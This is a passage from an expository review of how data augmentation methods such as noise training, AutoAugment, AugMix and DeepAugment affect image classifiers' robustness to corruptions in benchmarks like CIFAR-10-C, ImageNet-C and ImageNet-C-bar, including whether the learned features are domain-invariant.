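The results on CIFAR-10-C largely agree. Yin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a variant of ResNet with more features per layer, with and without Gaussian noise. Training with noise raised average accuracy over the 15 corruptions from 77% to 83%. Accuracy rose from 68% to 92% under shot noise and from 57% to 80% under glass blur, but fell from 82% to 57% under contrast and from 90% to 72% under fog. The mCE fell only from 100 to 98, because the error rate grew by a factor of 2.4 under contrast and 2.8 under fog, which nearly cancelled the gains on other corruptions.

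The explanation does not fit every corruption. Blur mainly affects high frequencies, yet noise training reduced accuracy under motion blur from 81% to 77% and barely changed accuracy under defocus blur.

Two experiments test the frequency explanation more directly. In one, Yin and colleagues added noise restricted to a band of frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one when the noise was in only the lowest frequencies, but the noise-trained network was far better on high-frequency noise. In the other, they trained a network without noise and put a filter in front of it that removed high frequencies. The filter raised accuracy under pixelation from 73% to 92% and under glass blur from 57% to 88%, but lowered it under contrast from 82% to 69% and under fog from 90% to 82%. Since removing high frequencies is enough to produce a trade-off similar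 to that of noise training, noise training plausibly causes its trade-off by shifting the network towards low frequencies.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes chosen to make it fail, produced the same shift. It raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 81% but reduced accuracy under fog to 73% and worsened the mCE to 108.

The size of the trade-off also depends on the training recipe. Yin and colleagues added noise to every training image, with a strength drawn at random for each batch, while Rusak and colleagues kept half of the images clean. Rusak and colleagues also developed adversarial noise training, in which a second network learns to generate the noise that increases the classifier's errors most. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) later tested a classifier trained this way on two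 groups of ImageNet-C corruptions. On the noises, blurs and pixelation, its mean corruption error was 60, compared with 81 for a plain ResNet-50. On the other seven corruptions, which include fog and contrast, it was 68 compared with 73. The benefit was much smaller on the second group. There was no overall loss, but the average could hide a loss on one of the seven corruptions.

### Noise with fog's frequencies makes fog harder

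If frequency were the whole explanation, low-frequency noise should protect against low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", a random sum of waves

$$\sum_{i,j}\varepsilon_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad \varepsilon_{i,j}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2),$$

in which they set each σ_{i,j} to match the typical strength of the fog corruption at that frequency. A network trained on this noise did become less sensitive to single low-frequency waves. But its accuracy under actual fog fell at every severity:

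| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Training on fog noise | 91% | 87% | 81% | 72% | 46% |

Yin and colleagues suggest that the difficulty arises because most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies. A network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss in performance, but it has less information left to rely on when noise disturbs the low ones.

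The noise matches how much fog changes the image at each frequency, but not how those changes line up with one another or with the picture. Fog lightens a picture and flattens its contrast, whereas each wave in the noise is as likely to darken a given spot as to lighten it. These differences may account for the result, and Yin and colleagues did not separate this possibility from their own explanation. Either way, the experiment shows that two distortions can have the same average frequency profile and still give no protection against each other.

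### Training on every corruption but one

In an appendix, Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one of 13 corruptions and tested them on the one left out. They excluded motion blur and snow because they could not apply them to the training images. They trained separately at each of five severities, and each result is the average over the five. The ordinary network is less accurate on corrupted images than on clean ones, where its accuracy is 96.3%. The last column below, calculated from their accuracies, gives the share of that gap that the training closed for each corruption.

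| Corruption left out | Ordinary training | Trained on the others | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 94.5% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 93.4% | 90% |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 93.5% | 89% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 95.0% | 89% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 93.7% | 89% |
| Zoom blur | 80.5% | 94.1% | 86% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 90.2% | 85% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 85.0% | 72% |
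| Elastic stretching | 86.0% | 92.2% | 61% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 90.2% | 56% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 88.1% | 49% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 90.6% | 10% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 94.1% | none |

Accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 corruptions, but this is weaker evidence of transfer than it first appears, because most of the corruptions with the largest gains closely resemble ones in the training set. A network tested on shot noise had trained on speckle and impulse noise, and one tested on Gaussian blur had trained on defocus, glass and zoom blur. Gaussian and defocus blur both average each pixel with its neighbours and differ mainly in the weights used in the average.

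Laugros and colleagues provide a way to measure such kinship. They train one network on corruption c₁, an identical one on c₂ and a third on clean images only. They define a network's robustness R to a corruption as its accuracy on the corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlapping score is then

$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\},$$

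where m₁ and m₂ are the networks trained on c₁ and c₂, and "std" is the one trained on clean images. Each fraction compares the gain from training on the other corruption with the gain from training on the tested corruption itself. If training on blur gives half the benefit against noise that noise training gives, and the reverse is also true, the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means that, on average over both directions, training on one corruption does not help against the other.

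Laugros and colleagues computed the score for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet classes and two network architectures, which gave very similar results. The noises overlapped strongly with one another. There was also significant overlap among the corruptions that damage texture (noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression). Apart from JPEG compression, these are the corruptions for which Yin and colleagues' training closed at least 72% of the gap.

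Similarity between corruptions therefore probably explains much of the pattern, but not all of it. Training on the other corruptions closed 61% of the gap for elastic stretching, although none of them obviously resembles it. Accuracy under the contrast corruption improved when the training set included fog, since both flatten the image, but accuracy under fog barely improved when the training set included contrast. Brightness had little room for improvement because the ordinary network was already within 1.4 points of its accuracy on clean images. Fog had more than six points to gain, so limited room does not explain its small improvement. The varied training set at least avoided the harm from training on Gaussian noise alone, which reduced accuracy under fog to 72%.

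Leaving out a whole family of corruptions, such as every kind of noise, would be more informative, but Yin and colleagues did not run that experiment. Their design also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because each network trained on the other corruptions at the severity used in the test. When a camera is used in bad weather, the severity isn't known in advance.

The result also seems to conflict with that of Geirhos and colleagues, whose networks failed on uniform noise after training on salt-and-pepper noise. Yin and colleagues' networks correctly classified 90% of images with impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, without having trained on it. The two studies used different images, noise strengths and ranges of training distortions, and Geirhos and colleagues also converted their noisy images to grey and reduced their contrast. No experiment here shows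 which difference matters.

Laugros and colleagues found two distortions that had an overlapping score of 0 with every corruption in ImageNet-C: a plain frame that covers the edges of the image, and a plain square placed at random over part of it. The network trained with adversarial noise had improved on both parts of ImageNet-C, but it did worse than a standard ResNet-50 on these two distortions. Its corruption error was 58 for the frame and 71 for the square, compared with 53 and 63 for the ResNet-50.

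### AutoAugment without brightness and contrast

Because of these trade-offs, Yin and colleagues tried a more varied augmentation, AutoAugment. It applies a mixture of image operations that its developers chose through an automated search for the highest accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations because both are also test corruptions.

On CIFAR-10-C, the network trained with AutoAugment reached an average accuracy of 86% and an mCE of 64, the best of the four training methods compared. Accuracy improved on every corruption except pixelation, where it fell from 73% to 71%. It rose from 82% to 95% under contrast and from 90% to 95% under fog, the two corruptions on which noise training had reduced accuracy most. Networks trained on the other corruptions had reached only 90.6% under fog. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 96.3% to 96.9%,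 whereas noise training had reduced it to 93.7%. On 12 corruptions of ImageNet photographs, AutoAugment raised average accuracy from 51% to 59%, compared with 57% for Gaussian noise, though accuracy under zoom blur fell from 37% to 34%.

Yin and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign that augmentation can lead to domain-invariant features. Nobody had chosen the operations to improve accuracy on corruptions, and the protection remained after Yin and colleagues removed the two operations that matched test corruptions. But the evidence is indirect, because they measured accuracy on listed corruptions rather than whether the features were invariant. The removal may also have been incomplete. The standard AutoAugment operations include automatic contrast stretching and histogram equalization, which spreads out the brightness values of an image. They do not mention removing either, and both are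 closer to the contrast corruption than a rotation is.

On ImageNet, the AutoAugment network withstood low and middle frequencies better than the networks with ordinary or noise training. But Yin and colleagues report that it did worse than ordinary training at some frequencies, which they show only as regions of the heat maps. The average score on CIFAR-10-C does not reveal this weakness. They found it only because they tested the network on waves that are not in the benchmark.

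## Do AugMix and similar methods still help on corruptions unlike their training images?

AutoAugment protected CIFAR-10 classifiers more evenly than noise training did, but its developers had to search for a good mixture of operations. At the end of 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues published AugMix, which picks operations at random and blends the results. They presented it as a way to withstand unforeseen corruptions. Later experiments tested how well it protects against corruptions that look unlike anything it produces.

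### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix uses operations from AutoAugment. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square) because these may overlap with ImageNet-C, and they added no noise or blur. Nine operations remain. Five are geometric, such as rotating or shifting the image, and four change its colours, such as solarizing, which inverts the bright pixels. For each training image, the program takes three steps:

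1. It builds three chains, each of one to three random operations with random strengths, and applies each chain to its own copy of the image.
2. It draws three random weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the three altered copies pixel by pixel.
3. It draws a random number m between 0 and 1 and blends that average with the original image.

If x is the original image, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the chains and w₁, w₂ and w₃ the weights, the result is

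$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x).$$

For example, with m = 0.4 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new image is 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second and 12% third. Hendrycks and colleagues blend because a long chain of operations soon makes a picture unrecognizable. Averaging several short chains gives as much variety and keeps the object visible.

### The consistency loss

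AugMix also changes what the network is trained to do. The program makes two blended versions of each image, and the network computes class probabilities for all three: p₀ for the original, p₁ and p₂ for the blends. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal L(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2),$$

where the first term is the ordinary classification loss on the original image with label y. The second term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree:

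$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\bigl(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\bigr),\qquad M=\tfrac13(p_0+p_1+p_2).$$

KL[p‖M] is the sum over classes of p·log(p/M). It is zero when p equals the average prediction M and grows as they move apart. Suppose the only classes are "dog" and "cat", and the network sees a picture of a dog. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.9 for the first blend and 0.3 for the second. The average is 0.7 and JS is about 0.19. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 12, so the JS term adds about 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.1 from the classification term.

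The loss compares predictions for versions of the same image, so it encourages transformation invariance only in the predictions. It does not require similar features, although *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which applies the same loss to other architectures, describes it as requiring both similar features and similar outputs. In a ResNet-50, the final layer turns 2,048 features into 1,000 class scores, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The predictions therefore depend on at most 999 combinations of the features, so the features can change in at least 1,049 independent directions without affecting the loss.

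Hendrycks and colleagues tested each part of AugMix with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training gave an average error of 26.9%. Training on single random chains of augmentations reduced it to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss to those chains reduced it to 14.7%. Blending chains without the loss gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Most of the gain came from varied training images rather than from the loss that explicitly trains for invariance. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4. It also lowered the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%.

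### Stylized-ImageNet, Patch Gaussian and DeepAugment

Three other methods from the same period alter different aspects of an image. Stylized-ImageNet repaints each photograph in the style of another picture, usually a painting. The outlines of the object survive, but its texture becomes arbitrary, so the network has to rely more on shape. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, describe a common way to do this. An encoder network computes features c of the photograph and s of the painting, and the program replaces the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature channel:

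$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s).$$

A second network turns the result back into an image.

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise only to a randomly placed square of the image. DeepAugment passes the image through a network that normally reproduces its input, but distorts the network's internal features. The output can have smeared colours, broken textures or warped edges that no simple filter would produce.

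### Shifted copies that look like motion blur

Training images can still look like the test images after the test corruptions are removed from the list of operations. Mintun and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a small experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained several networks, each with a single kind of operation, and overlaid random versions of it as AugMix does. None of the networks trained on motion blur, but those with geometric operations did much better under it than a network without them, while those with colour operations did no better. Overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces an image much like a photograph from a moving camera.

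The ImageNet results in the AugMix paper show a similar pattern. AugMix lowered the corruption error most for contrast, from 79 to 58, and next most for motion blur, from 84 to 66. Like AutoAugment, AugMix still includes automatic contrast stretching and histogram equalization, which both change an image's contrast. It also blends shifted copies of an image, which resembles motion blur.

### A distance between augmentations and corruptions

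To test whether similarity explains the gains more generally, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to measure it. They took a network trained without the augmentations under study and used its last hidden layer as a feature extractor f̂. They then described each transformation t by the average change it causes in these features:

$$f(t)=\mathbb E_{x}\bigl[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\bigr].$$

Two transformations count as similar if they shift the features in the same direction by the same amount, even if they change quite different pixels. A transformation to which the network is already invariant doesn't shift the features, so it lies at zero.

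A corruption such as fog and an augmentation scheme each produce many random variants. The distance between the averages of the two groups is a poor guide to whether the augmentation will help on the corruption, because a network can learn to handle a distortion from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues found this by training networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and testing them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in the mixture, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero.

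They therefore proposed the minimal sample distance (MSD), which uses only the training sample nearest to the average corruption:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\bigl\|f(a)-\mathbb E_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\bigr\|,$$

where p_a is the augmentation scheme, p_c the corruption and A a large random sample of transformations from p_a.

For example, suppose the features have a single dimension and a corruption lies at 10. A narrow scheme always produces transformations at 6, while a broad scheme produces them at 0 nine times out of ten and at 10 once. The narrow scheme looks better by average, since its average is 4 away from the corruption and the broad scheme's is 9 away. But the broad scheme has an MSD of 0, compared with 4 for the narrow one, because only the broad scheme would ever train the network on the corruption itself.

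### Does similarity predict error?

Mintun and colleagues formed every subset of AugMix's nine operations, which gives 2⁹ = 512 augmentation schemes. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each scheme, without the consistency loss, and measured its error on all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. They computed each MSD from 100,000 sampled transformations.

For each corruption, Mintun and colleagues then ranked the schemes by MSD and by error and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when a smaller distance always goes with a lower error and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. According to their supplement, it was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86) and lowest for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). When they extracted the features with a different architecture,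 most correlations were slightly lower, but the same three corruptions had the lowest correlations.

Schemes that included solarizing were much closer to impulse noise, since both put unexpected bright pixels into the image, but no closer to motion blur. Horizontal shifts brought a scheme closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise. Published methods followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions and also to glass blur, which leaves a kind of grain by randomly swapping neighbouring pixels.

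The correlation alone does not prove that similarity reduces error. A scheme with more operations produces more varied images, so one of them is more likely to be close to any given corruption, but variety might also help for other reasons. An experiment by Mintun and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of similarity. They drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, sorted them by their distance to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and trained networks on small subsets. Training on about 1,000 random transformations worked as well as the full method. Training on about 100 of the nearest ones worked better than the full method by roughly one percentage point, while training on the most distant ones reduced accuracy by about five points. Since all the transformations came from the same nine operations, this difference is good evidence that similarity itself matters, although the distant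 subset may also have contained more badly degraded images.

Mintun and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit comes from the stored averages and spreads that these networks use to rescale their features. They took a network trained without the augmentations and updated only these values on augmented images. The MSD still correlated with the error, though less strongly. Part of the protection therefore comes from rescaling existing features rather than learning new ones.

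### How ImageNet-C-bar was built

If AugMix and similar methods help because their training images resemble the test corruptions, the gains should shrink on dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues tested this by building a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, and a small-image version called CIFAR-10-C-bar.

They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and effects that hide parts of the picture. They kept the strengths low enough for people to recognize the objects. From these they assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions each, and admitted a candidate only if its average error for an ordinarily trained network was within one percentage point of the error on ImageNet-C. Without this condition, the search for distant corruptions would probably have picked the most destructive ones. The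 distance of a candidate set N from ImageNet-C was

$$d(N,C)=\mathbb E_{c\in N}\Bigl[\min_{c'\in C}\bigl\|f(c)-f(c')\bigr\|\Bigr],$$

where f is now averaged over the random variants of each corruption. A candidate therefore scores well only if its members are far from every corruption in ImageNet-C. The ten corruptions that contributed most to this distance became the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues fixed the procedure before they looked at the results of any augmentation method, so they did not select corruptions on which particular methods fail.

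### Errors on the old and new corruptions

All the networks below are ResNet-50s, and the figures are plain error rates, not mCE. The last two columns give the reduction in error relative to the baseline. Adversarial noise training comes from Rusak and colleagues.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
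| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method helped less on the new corruptions than on the original ones. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were equally good on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-C-bar Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept about three fifths. On CIFAR-10, AugMix reduced the error from 27.0% to 11.1% on the original corruptions and from 27.1% to 16.0% on the new ones.

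Mintun and colleagues checked whether the new corruptions are simply harder for any network that is better than the baseline by testing five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation. Three of them had lower error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C: a small vision transformer (41.1% against 44.5%), a ResNeSt (41.6% against 44.4%) and an EfficientNet (53.4% against 55.7%). The error of the other two rose by 0.1 and 1.1 points. One of the five, Noisy Student, does use augmentation in training, so the two groups of models are not fully separate. But error rose less for all five than for Stylized-ImageNet, AugMix, Patch Gaussian or DeepAugment, which suggests that the augmentation methods had benefited from resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

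The averages also conceal large differences between corruptions:

| Corruption in ImageNet-C-bar | Baseline | Patch Gaussian | AugMix | DeepAugment with AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | 68.6% | 60.3% | 43.2% | 34.9% |
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0% | 76.7% | 67.4% | 48.0% |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7% | 82.1% | 76.3% | 69.7% |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8% | 42.1% | 39.2% | 39.8% |
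| Checkerboard | 49.4% | 48.5% | 46.1% | 49.8% |
| Perlin noise | 34.3% | 34.6% | 32.4% | 30.6% |
| Plasma noise | 71.7% | 74.1% | 72.2% | 67.9% |
| Brown noise | 37.5% | 38.9% | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| Two kinds of sparkles, averaged | 54.6% | 54.3% | 54.4% | 53.6% |

The blue noise sample corruption, which scatters dark pixels over the image, accounts for nearly half of AugMix's total gain. AugMix did slightly worse than the baseline on plasma and brown noise, which vary smoothly across the image, and no method helped much with sparkles. Mintun and colleagues calculate that without blue noise sample and checkerboard in the benchmark, AutoAugment (57.3% error) and Patch Gaussian (57.2%) would have been level with the baseline (57.4%). AugMix would have had 54.3% error, and DeepAugment with AugMix would have kept a clear advantage at 49.8%.

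On CIFAR-10-C-bar, Patch Gaussian raised the error under chromatic aberration, which shifts the colour channels against each other, from 42.9% to 59.5%. AugMix reduced it from 42.9% to 19.2%.

### Two ways to read the result

The gains shrink when the corruptions don't resemble the training images, and they vanish on some corruptions. On a pessimistic view, much of the progress on ImageNet-C between 2019 and 2021 came from finding operations that look like its 15 corruptions. Mintun and colleagues compare the augmentations to a training set and the corruptions to a test set. By the standards of ordinary machine learning, both sets are tiny, with about ten operations and 15 corruptions. Mintun and colleagues recommend separate validation and test sets made of dissimilar transformations.

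AugMix and DeepAugment still beat the baseline on corruptions that an algorithm chose for being unlike ImageNet-C. The methods that kept most of their gains, AutoAugment, AugMix and DeepAugment, also produce the most varied images. Mintun and colleagues also attribute this to similarity, because a broad scheme is more likely to contain something close to a new corruption, and even rare examples suffice. Adding dissimilar operations does little harm as long as a similar one remains in the mix. They conclude that broad augmentation may achieve robustness to unknown corruptions.

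Both readings fit the results, because they describe the same mechanism for corruptions that are more or less similar to the training images. But the optimistic reading supports a more modest goal than learning domain-invariant features. If a network resists a corruption because its training images happened to include something similar, fixing each new failure still requires adding more kinds of images.

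The distance measure, MSD, has known weaknesses, which limit how strongly it supports this explanation. It places blue noise sample far from ImageNet-C, although that corruption is conceptually similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues suspect the measure is wrong here, perhaps because one corruption adds dark pixels and the other adds bright ones. The networks' large gains on blue noise sample support that suspicion. The MSD also fails for brightness, possibly because ordinary images vary so much in brightness that an average shift in features describes the corruption badly. It does not predict AutoAugment's error under fog either. It also does not explain why Stylized-ImageNet lost most of its advantage, since repainted photographs resemble neither list of corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this method mainly helps against high-frequency corruptions, of which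 ImageNet-C has more.

### Newer methods on both lists

Many later papers still report only scores that fit both readings. For example, *MoireDB* (2025), which blends interference patterns into training images, tests robustness to the 15 standard corruption types on CIFAR, and *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) tests corruption robustness on ImageNet-C. Results from papers that use both lists are more mixed than the 2021 results.

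Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, changed the network's weights instead of its training images. Between passes over the data, their method scores a layer's channels by how little their output changes when the image is distorted. It keeps the most stable half and replaces the others with flipped or shuffled copies of the stable ones. The figures below are mCE values for a ResNet-50, so they are not comparable with the error rates of Mintun and colleagues. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, TrivialAugment applies randomly selected operations from AutoAugment's set, and the modern recipe combines stronger augmentation with better optimization.

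| Training | C | C-bar | C, with the new method | C-bar, with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.7 | 79.4 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 | 68.1 | 75.4 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 75.5 | 67.7 | 75.7 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 71.4 | 68.1 | 71.1 |
| Modern recipe | 66.5 | 66.1 | 61.5 | 65.0 |

The new method's results follow the same pattern as those from 2021. The method improved every network's mCE on ImageNet-C by 2.6 to 5 points. On ImageNet-C-bar, the improvement was at most 1.2 points, and the networks trained with AugMix and TrivialAugment got slightly worse. Most of the improvement is therefore specific to the corruptions in ImageNet-C or similar ones. The method also reduced accuracy on clean images by one to two points.

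The first two columns do not show that pattern. AugMix improved on the plain network by 3.9 points on C and 4.6 on C-bar, and Mixup improved on it by 5.0 and 8.0. So methods do not always lose protection on dissimilar corruptions. Whether they do depends on the method and perhaps on the training recipe, since AugMix's mCE of 72.8 here is worse than the 68.4 in the original paper.

Siedel and colleagues tested a wide range of methods on small images. Their own method adds images generated by a diffusion model to the training set, restyles some of the images as paintings, and applies TrivialAugment. The table shows accuracy, so higher is better. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another.

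| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet-C | TinyImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.6% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 82.5% | 62.4% | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| TrivialAugment | 87.1% | 84.3% | 68.0% | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 74.6% | 80.3% | 68.3% | 30.3% | 38.2% |
| Synthetic images only added | 72.8% | 74.8% | 73.4% | 33.4% | 39.9% |
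| Full method | 91.4% | 86.1% | 73.1% | 49.3% | 44.7% |

On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix kept four fifths of its gain on CIFAR-10 but only about a quarter on TinyImageNet. The ranking of methods also depends on which corruptions are tested. TrivialAugment beats the combination of Mixup and CutMix by nine points on TinyImageNet-C but is slightly behind it on TinyImageNet-C-bar.

On TinyImageNet, TrivialAugment gained 6.4 points on the dissimilar corruptions and 6.1 on clean images. The full method gained 13.7 points on the dissimilar corruptions and 11.1 on clean images. Most of these improvements could come from a generally better classifier rather than from features that resist distortion. On the standard corruptions, however, the full method gained 24.6 points, far more than on clean images. Some of the general improvement probably comes from extra information, since a diffusion model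 trained on ImageNet generated the synthetic TinyImageNet pictures. Siedel and colleagues also report the best of three runs for each method, which makes small differences unreliable.

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) offer a different explanation for why some augmentations protect more widely. They argue that an augmentation helps if it sometimes produces images very close to the original. Training on images that fill in the neighbourhood of each original should lead to a flat minimum, where small changes to the network's weights barely raise its loss. They prove a bound on the error under new distributions that is tighter when the minimum is flat. Their theory depends on how close augmented images are to the clean image, whereas Mintun and colleagues look at how close they are to the corruption.

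Their experiments partly support the theory. On CIFAR-10, AugMix often produces images close to the original and DeepAugment never does. AugMix cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 30.5% to 15.2%, while DeepAugment raised it to 31.9%. On ImageNet, DeepAugment does produce nearby images, and it lowered the ImageNet-C score from 69.4 to 56.7 (lower is better). But AugMix produces them equally often on ImageNet and barely changed the score (69.3), so nearby images are not enough for a large gain.

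PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and similar patterns, again ranked first on CIFAR-10-C-bar, followed by AugMix, and DeepAugment again ranked last. Only this order is informative, because the values Yoo and Yoon report can hardly be ordinary error rates. Their value for AugMix is 1.73, well below the error of about 5% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for such a network on clean images.

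### Held-out corruptions that are close relatives

Some studies test on held-out corruptions that closely resemble the ones in training. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) train a teacher network on all 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. They then train a student network on clean images from a different dataset, with an extra loss that trains it to match the similarities between the teacher's representations of different images. They test the student on speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation, and describe the result as robustness to out-of-distribution images.

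These are the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning. Mintun and colleagues had already warned that the set resembles ImageNet-C too closely to test generalization to dissimilar corruptions. The teacher was trained on Gaussian and shot noise, which are similar to speckle noise, and on four kinds of blur other than Gaussian blur. Yin and colleagues' leave-one-out experiment had shown that training on similar corruptions strongly protects against speckle noise and Gaussian blur.

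The student improved without training on any corrupted images. When the teacher had trained on CIFAR-10 and the student on CIFAR-100, the student's accuracy over clean and corrupted test images rose by 4.5 percentage points on average across three architectures. This is evidence that robustness can pass from one network and dataset to another through the structure of the representation. The result doesn't show protection against unfamiliar distortions, because the teacher had trained on distortions closely related to at least two of the four test corruptions.

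## Are the internal features of augmentation-trained networks domain-invariant?

A network can classify corrupted images correctly without having invariant features, and the consistency loss in AugMix compares only predictions. So researchers have to examine a network's layers directly to find out whether augmentation makes its features invariant. Piratla and Shankar did this in a 2020 workshop paper, running three tests on networks trained with AugMix. They concluded that these networks use specialized features for augmented images instead of relying on features common to clean and augmented ones.

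### Telling clean and augmented images apart

For the first test, Piratla and Shankar trained a linear domain discriminator on 40,000 representations, half from clean images and half from augmented ones. They ran it on the representation that enters the final classification layer and on the representation one layer earlier. The table below gives the discriminator's accuracy on new images, where 50% is chance. AllConv is a small network built from convolutional layers.

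| Dataset and network | One layer earlier | Final representation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AllConv | 100% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 85.5% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-100, AllConv | 100% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 84.8% | 51.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.8% | 54.5% |

The discriminator does little better than guessing at telling clean images from augmented ones using the final representation, but one layer earlier its accuracy is at least 75%. For ResNet-50, the proxy A-distance, which runs from 0 to 2, is 1.07 at the earlier layer and 0.18 at the final one. Piratla and Shankar take the earlier layer's high accuracy as a sign that clean and augmented images share few of the network's parameters.

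### Splitting the classifier into common and specific parts

The second test concerns how features relate to labels. Piratla and Shankar took the final representations of 20,000 clean and 20,000 augmented training images and fitted the best linear classifier to each group separately. They then wrote the two sets of weights as

$$w_{\text{clean}}=w_c+\gamma_{\text{clean}}w_s,\qquad w_{\text{aug}}=w_c+\gamma_{\text{aug}}w_s,\qquad w_c\perp w_s .$$

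The common part w_c is the same in both classifiers. The specific part w_s enters each with its own strength γ, and the two parts must be at right angles. The result of the test is the size of the specific parts relative to the common one:

$$\frac{\lVert[\gamma_{\text{clean}}w_s,\ \gamma_{\text{aug}}w_s]\rVert}{\lVert[w_c,\ w_c]\rVert}.$$

If every feature had the same relation to the labels in both groups, the two classifiers would agree and the ratio would be close to 0. The ratio was 0.6 for AllConv and 0.4 for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, 0.5 and 0.2 for the same networks on CIFAR-100, and 0.5 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Piratla and Shankar conclude that the networks have features that favour one of the two groups.

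Such a ratio can reflect a real failure of invariance. Suppose there are two features, and the weights for the class "dog" are (1, 0.7) on clean images and (1, −0.3) on augmented ones. The classifiers differ only in their weight on the second feature, so w_c is (1, 0), w_s is (0, 1), and the strengths are 0.7 and −0.3. The ratio is √(0.49 + 0.09) / √2, or about 0.54. The second feature is evidence for a dog in clean images and against one in augmented images.

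But weights of (1, 0.7) and (1, 0.3) give the same ratio, and there the second feature is evidence for a dog in both groups, only weaker in one. Because the two parts must be at right angles, the method assigns the whole second feature to the specific part, including the 0.3 that both classifiers share. So we can't tell from a ratio of 0.5 whether features change their meaning or only their strength.

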